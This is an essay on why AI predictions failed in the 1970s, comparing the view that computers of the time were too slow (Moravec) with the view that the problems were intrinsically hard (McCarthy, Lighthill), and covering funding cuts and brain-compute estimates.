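# What the AI failures of the 1970s say about which problems are solvable today

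## What had AI researchers promised by the 1970s, and what had they delivered?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or holding a conversation. It became a named field in the summer of 1956, when mathematicians and computer scientists met for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College in the United States. John McCarthy, the professor who coined the name, wanted to find out whether people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

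Several of the founders of AI expected machines to rival people within ten or twenty years. By the mid-1970s this was clearly not going to happen on schedule, and sceptics have cited the failed predictions ever since as a warning against optimism about AI. How seriously to take this warning depends on why the predictions failed. According to the hardware explanation, early AI failed mainly because its computers were too slow and had too little memory. The rival explanation is intrinsic difficulty, meaning that the problems themselves are hard and remain so however fast the computer is. The difference matters to someone who takes up an unsolved problem today on a machine many thousands of times faster, because the extra speed is more likely to help if the hardware explanation is right.

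### How the programs worked

Most AI programs of the period used an approach called symbolic AI. A programmer wrote facts and rules about a subject as symbols, and the program manipulated the symbols to draw conclusions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the leading figures in symbolic AI, believed that a system with enough structured facts would eventually show broad intelligence.

A toy problem from the University of Edinburgh, described by Michie (1973) in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, illustrates the method. A blind robot operates in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can go to a place, pick up a random object from where it stands, or let go of what it holds. Every object "here" is red, and the goal is to get a red object "there". The programmer states the physics of this world in formal logic: no object is in both places at once, whatever the robot holds is where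 the robot is, and once it lets go it holds nothing. The program must then prove that some sequence of actions achieves the goal, in this case letting go, going "here", picking up an object and going "there". Because the program cannot assume that things stay the same, the programmer must also state everything each action leaves unchanged, for instance that letting go of an object does not move it. Michie reported that these many extra statements made automatic deduction intractable even in this two-place world.

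Finding such a chain takes search, the other main ingredient of symbolic AI. Game-playing programs used the standard form of it. From the current position, the program generates each legal move, each reply to each move, and so on down to some limit. It scores every position at that limit with a rough formula, such as the number of pieces it is ahead. Then it works backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's, and plays the move that comes out best. The rule worked well in practice, although Michie noted that nobody had ever formally justified it. The difficulty is that the number of positions grows exponentially with each turn the program looks ahead. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means a million positions and looking twelve ahead means a trillion. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and Michie thought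 that almost the whole craft of an AI researcher lay in fighting it.

Researchers reduced search mainly by giving programs knowledge. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, identified organic molecules from laboratory readings. For one of the compounds that Michie tabulated, an ether, the chemical formula alone allows 11,428,365 different structures. Mass spectrometer readings and the program's stored theory of chemical stability cut these to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single candidate. In a puzzle of McCarthy's, knowledge removes the need for search entirely. Two opposite corner squares are removed from a checkerboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain. Trial and error is hopeless, especially on a larger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves unequal numbers of black and white squares. Each domino covers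 one of each, so the answer is no. A faster machine doesn't help with this puzzle if it can only search, so slow hardware doesn't explain every failure. Programs of the time could use shortcuts of this kind only if a person supplied them.

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that someone has written. It consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. After each example, a procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections to bring the output closer to the right answer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the pioneering machine, the perceptron, at Cornell with money from the US Navy. It had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 units, and a single output. In 1958 the New York Times quoted Rosenblatt as saying that it would be "the first device to think as the human brain".

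### What the founders predicted

The best-known promises date from 14 November 1957, when Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research is the mathematics of scheduling, stock control and similar problems with a clear numerical goal. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the talk, predicted that computers would soon move on to the messier problems that managers settle by judgement. Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

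He put no date on that, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the four predictions with much of the surrounding text, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the fourth in full.

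Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". His examples included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, and the theorem prover he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw. These were weak evidence for a ten-year forecast. In 1967 the world chess champion was still human, and no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

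In 1960 Simon wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Critics still quote this, usually without what came next. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original documents for many early forecasts and points out that Simon went on to discuss the jobs people would keep, which were operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service work. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That seems too generous, because Simon's argument rested on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even when one party is better at everything. Simon thought machines would be "technologically" able to do any work, but that using them would pay "economically" for only some of it. The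 context therefore softens his forecast about employment considerably but hardly changes his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good went further and gave dates. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Its builders could educate it and ask it to design a better machine, and science would develop explosively. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978 and cost between 50 million and 5 billion dollars. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) moved the date sixteen years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", which he had defined in 1965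 as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". In 1967 he said he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within "a generation", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" by then. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s.

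A much more extravagant forecast is also attributed to Minsky, but it is probably not his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a long article in Life magazine in November 1970 about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to the quotation, and some months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought fifteen years more likely.

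Minsky denied saying the words that Life attributed to him. Histories of the field report that he wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview printed in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, complained that the reporter had described demonstrations he never saw. He said the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and had nothing running. The article also misspells Shakey's name throughout, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon alone for months. According to one historian, it could barely manage a straight corridor. However, nobody seems to have produced Minsky's rebuttal, and his later account of his views in 1970 is hard to check. He recalled sharing McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest version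 Muehlhauser could find is from 1977. It is sensible to give the Life quotation no weight. Simon's speech and Minsky's own book are enough to make the case that the founders were too optimistic.

### What everybody else expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were more optimistic than some other researchers, as people who publish forecasts tend to be. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked Minsky how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

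The best evidence about ordinary opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results as a graph. By Muehlhauser's percentages, 27% expected a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the total is 101% because of rounding). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question, with a median of 50 years, which was further off than in almost every survey since. The poll was crude. It seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who thought 35 years likely may have ticked 50, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear who ran the poll or how. Still, Grace could find only eleven other forecasts from before 1980.

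In 1972, at least, the field as a whole was not promising thinking machines by 1980, contrary to the usual story. Some of the change since the 1950s may have come from experience, since the respondents had by then watched the field for sixteen years, but there is no poll from 1957 to compare. In June 1972 ten researchers, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. They took the prospect of machine intelligence seriously but did not act as if it were close. Powell, in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, finds that they actively predicted its risks and put off doing anything about them to an uncertain future.

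### What existed by about 1976

By the 1970s, AI researchers had delivered a good deal. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play far better than he did and could occasionally beat champions. Chess programs played like good amateurs. DENDRAL outperformed chemists with doctorates on certain classes of molecule. Mathlab, developed over ten years at MIT, was in many ways better at algebra and calculus than most people trained in them. NASA scientists could type questions about Moon rocks in English and get answers from a database. A robot arm at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, using touch without vision.

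Each of these worked inside a fence. The programs that understood typed English needed a restricted grammar and vocabulary, and those that took spoken commands knew about a hundred words. In vision, a program could decide whether or not there was a screw on the end of a shaft. Hans Moravec, a researcher at Stanford who was trying to steer a vehicle by television camera, surveyed the scene in an essay he first drafted in 1976. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, found performance most disappointing in what people do most naturally: seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. (He blamed the machines.)

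Michie had made the same observation about robotics. People think walking through a room or fitting two parts together is easy, he wrote, because they don't notice their lifetime of practice: "every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks." By his criteria, the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back was not intelligent, because a few equations described everything in its world and programmers had prepared a routine for each probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine. The stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, or it might be raining, and no programmer could list every possibility beforehand.

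Language was open-ended in the same way. Michie took two example sentences from Terry Winograd, whose program at MIT could hold a dialogue about a small subject using an internal model of that subject. City councilmen refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate because "they feared violence", or because "they advocated revolution". Any reader knows that "they" are the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, but Michie wrote that the knowledge needed to tell reaches into almost every corner of social and political life. He called language interpretation the "graveyard" of many well-financed translation projects. Even so, he thought in 1973 that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, were "not very far off".

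Danny Hillis first visited the AI laboratory at MIT as a freshman in 1974 and remembered it as being in "explosive growth". By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

### Who lost their funding

Governments paid for nearly all of this research, and they lost patience with parts of it at different times, starting with machine translation. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and support for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

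Symbolic AI lost funding in the 1970s. Its main American sponsor was DARPA, the research agency of the Defense Department. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA to favour work with a military mission over basic research. Wikipedia's *AI winter* also lists DARPA's frustration with a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University between 1971 and 1975, and its cutbacks to academic AI in 1973 and 1974. In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, so it asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outside opinion. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), was severely critical, and after it came out in 1973 the government ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

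Histories often call what followed the first "AI winter" and date it from 1974 to 1980. Nils Nilsson, another leader of the Shakey project, disagreed in *Boomtimes* (Nilsson, 2013). He granted that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made trouble for basic research, but argued that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry, and he described roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom. Other signs fit his account. In October 1975 Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the citation, printed at the start of Newell and Simon (1976), praised their basic contributions to AI. In 1978 a working group on university curricula recommended an elective course in AI. Computer science as a whole was growing too, with American universities awarding 15,121 bachelor's degrees in it in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years before,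 according to Communications of the ACM.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The remaining money went increasingly to expert systems, programs that stored the knowledge of specialists in one narrow field. Nilsson himself wrote in 1995 that AI had turned to these in the 1970s partly because building general intelligent systems was "very hard". The field could therefore prosper while giving up its original goal. The cuts are also a poor measure of failure, because the Mansfield Amendment changed what the Defense Department could pay for and would have hurt basic AI research whether or not the programs were any good.

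### The machine they worked on

From the late 1960s, the standard computer for AI research was the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10. Engineers then measured a computer's speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. The usual PDP-10 model ran at about 1 MIPS. Its main memory held 262,144 words of 36 bits each, a little over one megabyte. It drew 10 kilowatts and cost about half a million dollars new. The largest scientific computers were about a hundred times faster and sold for around $10 million.

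Researchers seldom had a whole PDP-10 to themselves. Moravec estimated that sharing the machine left each user about a tenth of its power. Writing in a convenient programming language made programs another ten times slower, and running them through an interpreter, which translates each line as it goes, could make them ten times slower again. That left a thousandth of 1 MIPS for someone who wanted to try out an idea quickly. An ordinary single-user laptop of 2026, with 16 gigabytes of memory and a processor that executes some 100 billion instructions a second, has about 14,000 times the memory of the PDP-10 and 100,000 times the speed.

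Each failure in the 1970s was the failure of a particular program on a particular machine. A missed target date or a cancelled grant doesn't show whether the program or the machine was at fault, and the problem itself may have been solvable. A problem counts as solvable here if some program could do the task, people can find that program, and it can run on machines they can build. Able people worked for about twenty years on sight, speech, translation and common sense without succeeding, mostly with symbolic methods and on computers of about 1 MIPS or less. How much should their failure lower our estimate of the chance that such problems are solvable now?

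## Did researchers at the time blame their computers?

Most of the leading AI researchers of the 1970s did not blame their computers. John McCarthy, head of the Stanford AI laboratory, held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theory. He joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. His doctoral student Hans Moravec disagreed. In the early 1970s Moravec had tried to make the laboratory's PDP-10 judge distances from pairs of pictures. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that it quickly became obvious the machine had nowhere near the speed or memory to do even that in real time.

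Moravec put his case in an essay dated 12 May 1976, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). Within three weeks McCarthy had written a page of blunt comments on it. (They stayed on good terms. In 1980 McCarthy praised Moravec highly in a letter of recommendation from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1980).)

### A shortfall of a million

Moravec started from the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from each human eye to the brain, so he treated each view as a picture of a million points, or pixels. Nerve cells in and near the retina apply simple operations to this picture, such as picking out edges. A computer can do something similar by subtracting from each pixel the average of the pixels around it, which flattens the smooth areas and leaves the edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that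 performs one such operation. If all of it works as hard as the retina, every picture goes through 1,000 operations. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which gives

1,000 operations × 10 pictures a second = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.

On a PDP-10, even a tightly written program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A full picture of a million pixels is about 16 times larger, so it would take 160 seconds. One second of human sight required 10,000 of these operations, which would take the PDP-10 1.6 million seconds, or about eighteen days. The machine was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this figure to 100,000 to allow for a clever program that skipped operations where the picture didn't need them.

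The 1,000 is the least certain number here, because biologists had worked out only what the first few layers of cells did, and Moravec assumed that the rest did a similar amount of work. He therefore checked the result another way. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion changes a second. The PDP-10 made about 8.5 million by a comparable measure. Moravec called the ratio "about a million", although it is closer to five million.

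Moravec added a qualification that weakens the case for blaming the computers. A processor built from 100,000 switching parts, each able to change ten million times a second, could in principle make a trillion changes a second, one-fortieth of his figure for the brain. Most of the gap between actual computers and the brain arose because a general-purpose computer carries out one instruction at a time. Engineers could have recovered much of the lost power by rewiring the parts for a single task, but they would have had to know what to wire. Even by Moravec's numbers, then, some of the shortfall in speed came from a lack of knowledge.

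### The analogy with flight

Moravec compared AI to flight to argue that more speed could produce intelligence. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. He wrote that a flying machine is "heartbreakingly difficult" to build without enough power for its weight, and gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example. Even a roof shingle will fly if it has enough power. Engineers refined their theory of lift and turbulence after they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment on. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles because they couldn't afford an engine.

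Brains correspond to birds in this argument, and Moravec thought that evolution had produced intelligence more than once. The octopus's ancestors split from ours when animals had only a primitive nerve net, yet an octopus in a film he cites works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence repeatedly, engineers should be able to produce it too.

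This is a good argument that intelligence is physically possible, but a poor guide to how long people will take to find the design. McCarthy objected that evolution and engineering have different options. The history of flight also supports Moravec's moral less well than he suggested. In 1903 Langley tested a full-sized aircraft with a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac River. Nine days after its last crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower and a much better method of control.

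Moravec also tried to explain why his colleagues had stopped talking about their machines. In the early days, he wrote, many of them suspected that computers were far too small, but they hoped that mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then became ten times better every five years, and the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He thought people then let the subject drop, partly from wishful thinking and partly because they feared that funders would decide AI was impractical. He accused the most influential of them of "scientific snobbery" for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover and machines that would follow easily from them. Moravec was guessing at the motives of people he disagreed with. They may simply have stopped blaming the computers because twenty years of improvements had brought few results.

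### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976) doubted Moravec's conclusions in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. He disagreed with Moravec more about why AI had failed so far than about whether to buy faster computers.

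Moravec wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that use enormous amounts of simple computing instead of clever techniques, and that the machines were too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own arithmetic to show why.

A slow computer can do any calculation that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. Moravec estimated that seeing takes 1,000 operations per picture and that each takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, so one picture needs 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy estimated that the newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec could not have driven a vehicle at that speed, but he could have photographed a room, left the computer running for two days and come back to a description of the furniture. If his programs lacked only speed, this slow success "should be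 demonstrable", but nobody had demonstrated it. McCarthy added that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

The objection is stronger if we allow for skipping unnecessary operations, as Moravec did. He cut the gap by a factor of 16, which reduces the time for one picture on the old machine to 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. McCarthy thought the reduction should be larger.

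### Could a slow machine have succeeded?

Moravec could have answered that the PDP-10 was short of memory as well as speed. Its main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-pixel picture with 256 shades of grey takes up 8 million, which leaves almost no room for a program. Moravec had noted that his 160 seconds applied only "if storage constraints permitted it". But the computer could have kept the picture on a disk and processed it one strip at a time. At the speed Moravec gives for his laboratory's disk, reading the whole picture and writing it back would add only about two and a half seconds to the 160 seconds of computing.

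Lack of memory is a much better excuse if seeing requires a large store of knowledge, such as what chairs look like from every angle. A program like that has to look things up in an unpredictable order, and fetching each item from a disk would make it very slow. Moravec made this point about a machine he wanted to build from thousands of linked processors. He wrote that simulating it on an ordinary computer was "next to useless", because the simulation would spend its time going to the disk and could run only the most trivial tests. He later estimated that the human brain stores about 100 million megabytes, against roughly one megabyte in a PDP-10. A program of that size could not have run even slowly in 1976, because there was nowhere to store it. But Moravec had based his estimate of the gap on a thousand simple operations applied one after another, not on a store of knowledge, and the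 memory was nearly adequate for those operations.

Moravec's better answer is that slow computers hold up the development of a program. McCarthy's two days are the running time of a finished program that works the first time. In a later version of the essay, Moravec described the research on his vehicle. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, to find out whether a change had helped. Some of his best ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a typical test would have taken days or weeks. One of these ideas was to take pictures more often than every two feet. It needed very little extra programming and was almost certain to help, but he couldn't reasonably try it.

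To take invented but modest numbers, suppose a researcher has to try 1,000 versions of a vision program before one works, and tests each version on 20 pictures. At 160,000 seconds a picture, the tests take a century. On McCarthy's faster machine they take twenty years, and on a machine a million times faster than the PDP-10 they take less than an hour. The computer time that Moravec had already used was enough for a handful of pictures at 160,000 seconds each.

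The same argument appeared eleven years later on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In *Re: Processing*, a user at Carnegie Mellon University called ram (1987) agreed that a finished algorithm could run slowly on ordinary hardware but asked how anyone was supposed to develop it there. The first working version of a method might be several orders of magnitude slower than the version people eventually use. The post gives an example from a talk by Moravec. Early robots stored the obstacles around them as geometric shapes and planned paths as lines between them. This worked badly because the sensors were unreliable and a shape could only be recorded as present or absent. A better method divides the space into a grid and records how likely it is that each square contains something. Every new reading adjusts these numbers, and the robot follows a path as water runs downhill, treating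 likely obstacles as high ground. The grid method is simpler, but it needs so much more computing that a programmer with a slow machine has little reason to think of it.

This answer keeps the hardware explanation but changes it. In 1976 Moravec said, roughly, that researchers had the right programs and lacked the machines to run them. This answer requires him to argue instead that slow machines kept researchers from finding the right programs. McCarthy would then be right that the ideas of the time were inadequate. The remaining dispute is whether faster machines would have led researchers to better ideas, and thinking about a single picture cannot settle that.

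*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that vision programs could by then find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene, such as a bin of parts, in an hour or so on a 10 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS that would take about ten hours, so a PDP-10 could have done it overnight if the program had fitted into its memory. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow success was possible for some kinds of seeing, but researchers wrote these programs on faster machines, as Moravec would have expected. Other successes would have been out of reach in practice. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS it would have needed nearly five years, and no laboratory would have given up its main computer for that long when the program might never find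 a proof.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the machines of the late 1970s had been fast enough, but that people had not known how to program them. He argued that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, its designers do not understand the task well enough to do it efficiently. That may be true, but it makes his position very hard to test. If a program succeeded on a fast machine, he would take its need for speed as a sign that its designers did not understand the task. Only an efficient program on an old machine could prove him right, and he did not have such a program.

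In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, Moravec wrote that believing existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". The distinction seems sensible. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and a computer has to process all of it, while a chain of reasoning may involve only a few dozen facts.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 Moravec had a new argument, that AI researchers had never got the benefit of faster computers. He was replying to sceptics who said that AI had advanced very little while computers had become enormously faster. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

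In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in the world, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the 1960s they bought medium-sized machines with similar speed. Military funding fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam War, and researchers spent the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. The manufacturer gave Stanford its KL-10, which Moravec rated at 1.5 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought the VAX, which cost $100,000 and provided 1 MIPS. By the middle of the decade individual researchers had their own workstations, which cost about $10,000 and also provided 1 MIPS. Progress in electronics had gone into making computers cheaper and more numerous, so more people did AI research but each program had no more computing power than before. Moravec (1998) named a few exceptions in *The big freeze*, chiefly chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering,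 where prestige or profit justified buying the largest machines.

The computing power available to AI programs began to rise after 1990, reaching about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, computers began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec wrote that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting".

If the flat line is right, the long record of failure is weaker evidence that the problems were intrinsically difficult. Thirty years of failure on steadily more powerful machines would be good evidence of that, but thirty years at the same speed is close to repeating one experiment. The later attempts did bring new ideas, so they count for something, but they are little evidence of what would happen at 1,000 MIPS. The flat line would also count against the innocent explanation for why researchers stopped blaming their computers, since the improvements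 they saw around them had mostly not reached their own programs.

AI's recovery in the 1990s is weaker evidence than it seems that slow computers had held the field back, because methods changed at the same time. Moravec's own example is software that reads printed text. At about 10 MIPS, the good programs used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Faster machines made learning practical, but people still had to replace the hand-designed detectors with programs that learned.

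### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any AI researcher could use. If it depends on the typical computer, funders could speed AI up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If it depends on the fastest, a chart of typical machines is irrelevant, and Moravec would have to show that no researcher had anything better. Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

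Moravec had spent a sabbatical in 1992 at the company that made that machine, trying half a dozen ways of running his robot program on 4,096 processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of them, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He said that other users had the same trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use. All the money spent on AI over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, and most of those that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He added that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need a supercomputer.

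Moravec answered the question about firing people with a small model. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. The researchers would then have enough power in year 20. If funders dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, those ten would have enough in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Many discoveries depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete without a rule for how the number of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. By this stage Moravec was defending a more moderate claim than his original one. He argued that computer power was "the pacing factor" under current conditions, and that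 other bottlenecks would appear if anyone suddenly had a great deal of it.

Hanson's other objection is stronger. Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed slow processors were limiting progress there. They chose problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, meaning the facts that somebody would have to put into the program. If these judgments were right, faster computers would improve the first set of fields but not the second. Moravec drew his evidence from the first set, so it shows little about common sense.

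Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. Most of what makes people clever is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up collecting that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, saying only that he hoped a commercial robot industry would gather the data.

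Hanson was right about the limits of the evidence, but his objection also supports Moravec's argument. It implies that many researchers did blame their computers, at least for problems like vision and speech, before faster machines arrived. Those fields improved when the machines came. This is better evidence for the hardware explanation than a pattern noticed afterwards, although it covers only those fields. Where researchers blamed a lack of knowledge instead, the record up to 1998 supports neither side, because hardly anyone had tried those problems on fast machines.

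### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power again started from the eye, but used only the retina. The retina processes ten images a second and makes about a million edge and motion detections in each. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain would need 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

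This figure is very uncertain, because reasonable methods gave results that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, objected in the same set of comments that the retina is unusually specialised tissue. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would bring the total down to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (He said this made Moravec's figure too small, but it makes the figure too large.) He also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS.

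Moravec's own estimates had moved too, as he later described.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030, for about $1,000 |

The dates in Moravec's early predictions were badly wrong. In 1976 he predicted that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a million small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS in a workstation still cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, so a million of them would have cost $10 billion. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), the questioner pointed out that human-level robots were still forty years away, just as they had been in 1988. Asked whether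 they were like fusion power, Moravec began his reply by urging patience.

Moravec's 1998 forecast of when the hardware would arrive was better supported, because he had charted the cost of computing back to 1900. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace of the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016, and at one every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, until about 2024. The main processor of an ordinary laptop in 2026 still has only about a thousandth of that speed, but graphics chips, which do many simple operations at once, come much closer. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of questions for an interviewer, calls his lower forecast of 1988 "remarkably accurate".

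Moravec was less accurate about the programs. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots. In 2026 he told an interviewer that AI was broadly on the track he had predicted. But according to Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he admitted one important mistake. He had expected people to build advanced AI from modules, coding each ability by hand, and had not foreseen that neural networks would learn those abilities from data.

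## What reasons were there to think the problems themselves were too hard?

Moravec thought AI was short of computing power. Sir James Lighthill thought extra power would achieve little, because the number of possibilities a program has to examine grows much faster than computers improve. His report is the best-known argument that the problems themselves were too hard. Around the same time, mathematicians identified a large class of problems for which nobody knew a fast method, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs would never match people by following rules, because people don't think that way.

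AI could have been possible even if all of these people were right. An argument against one method does not count against others, and an argument about a class of problems may not cover the cases people want solved. Only an argument that applied to every possible machine would have been a reason to give up.

### Lighthill's report

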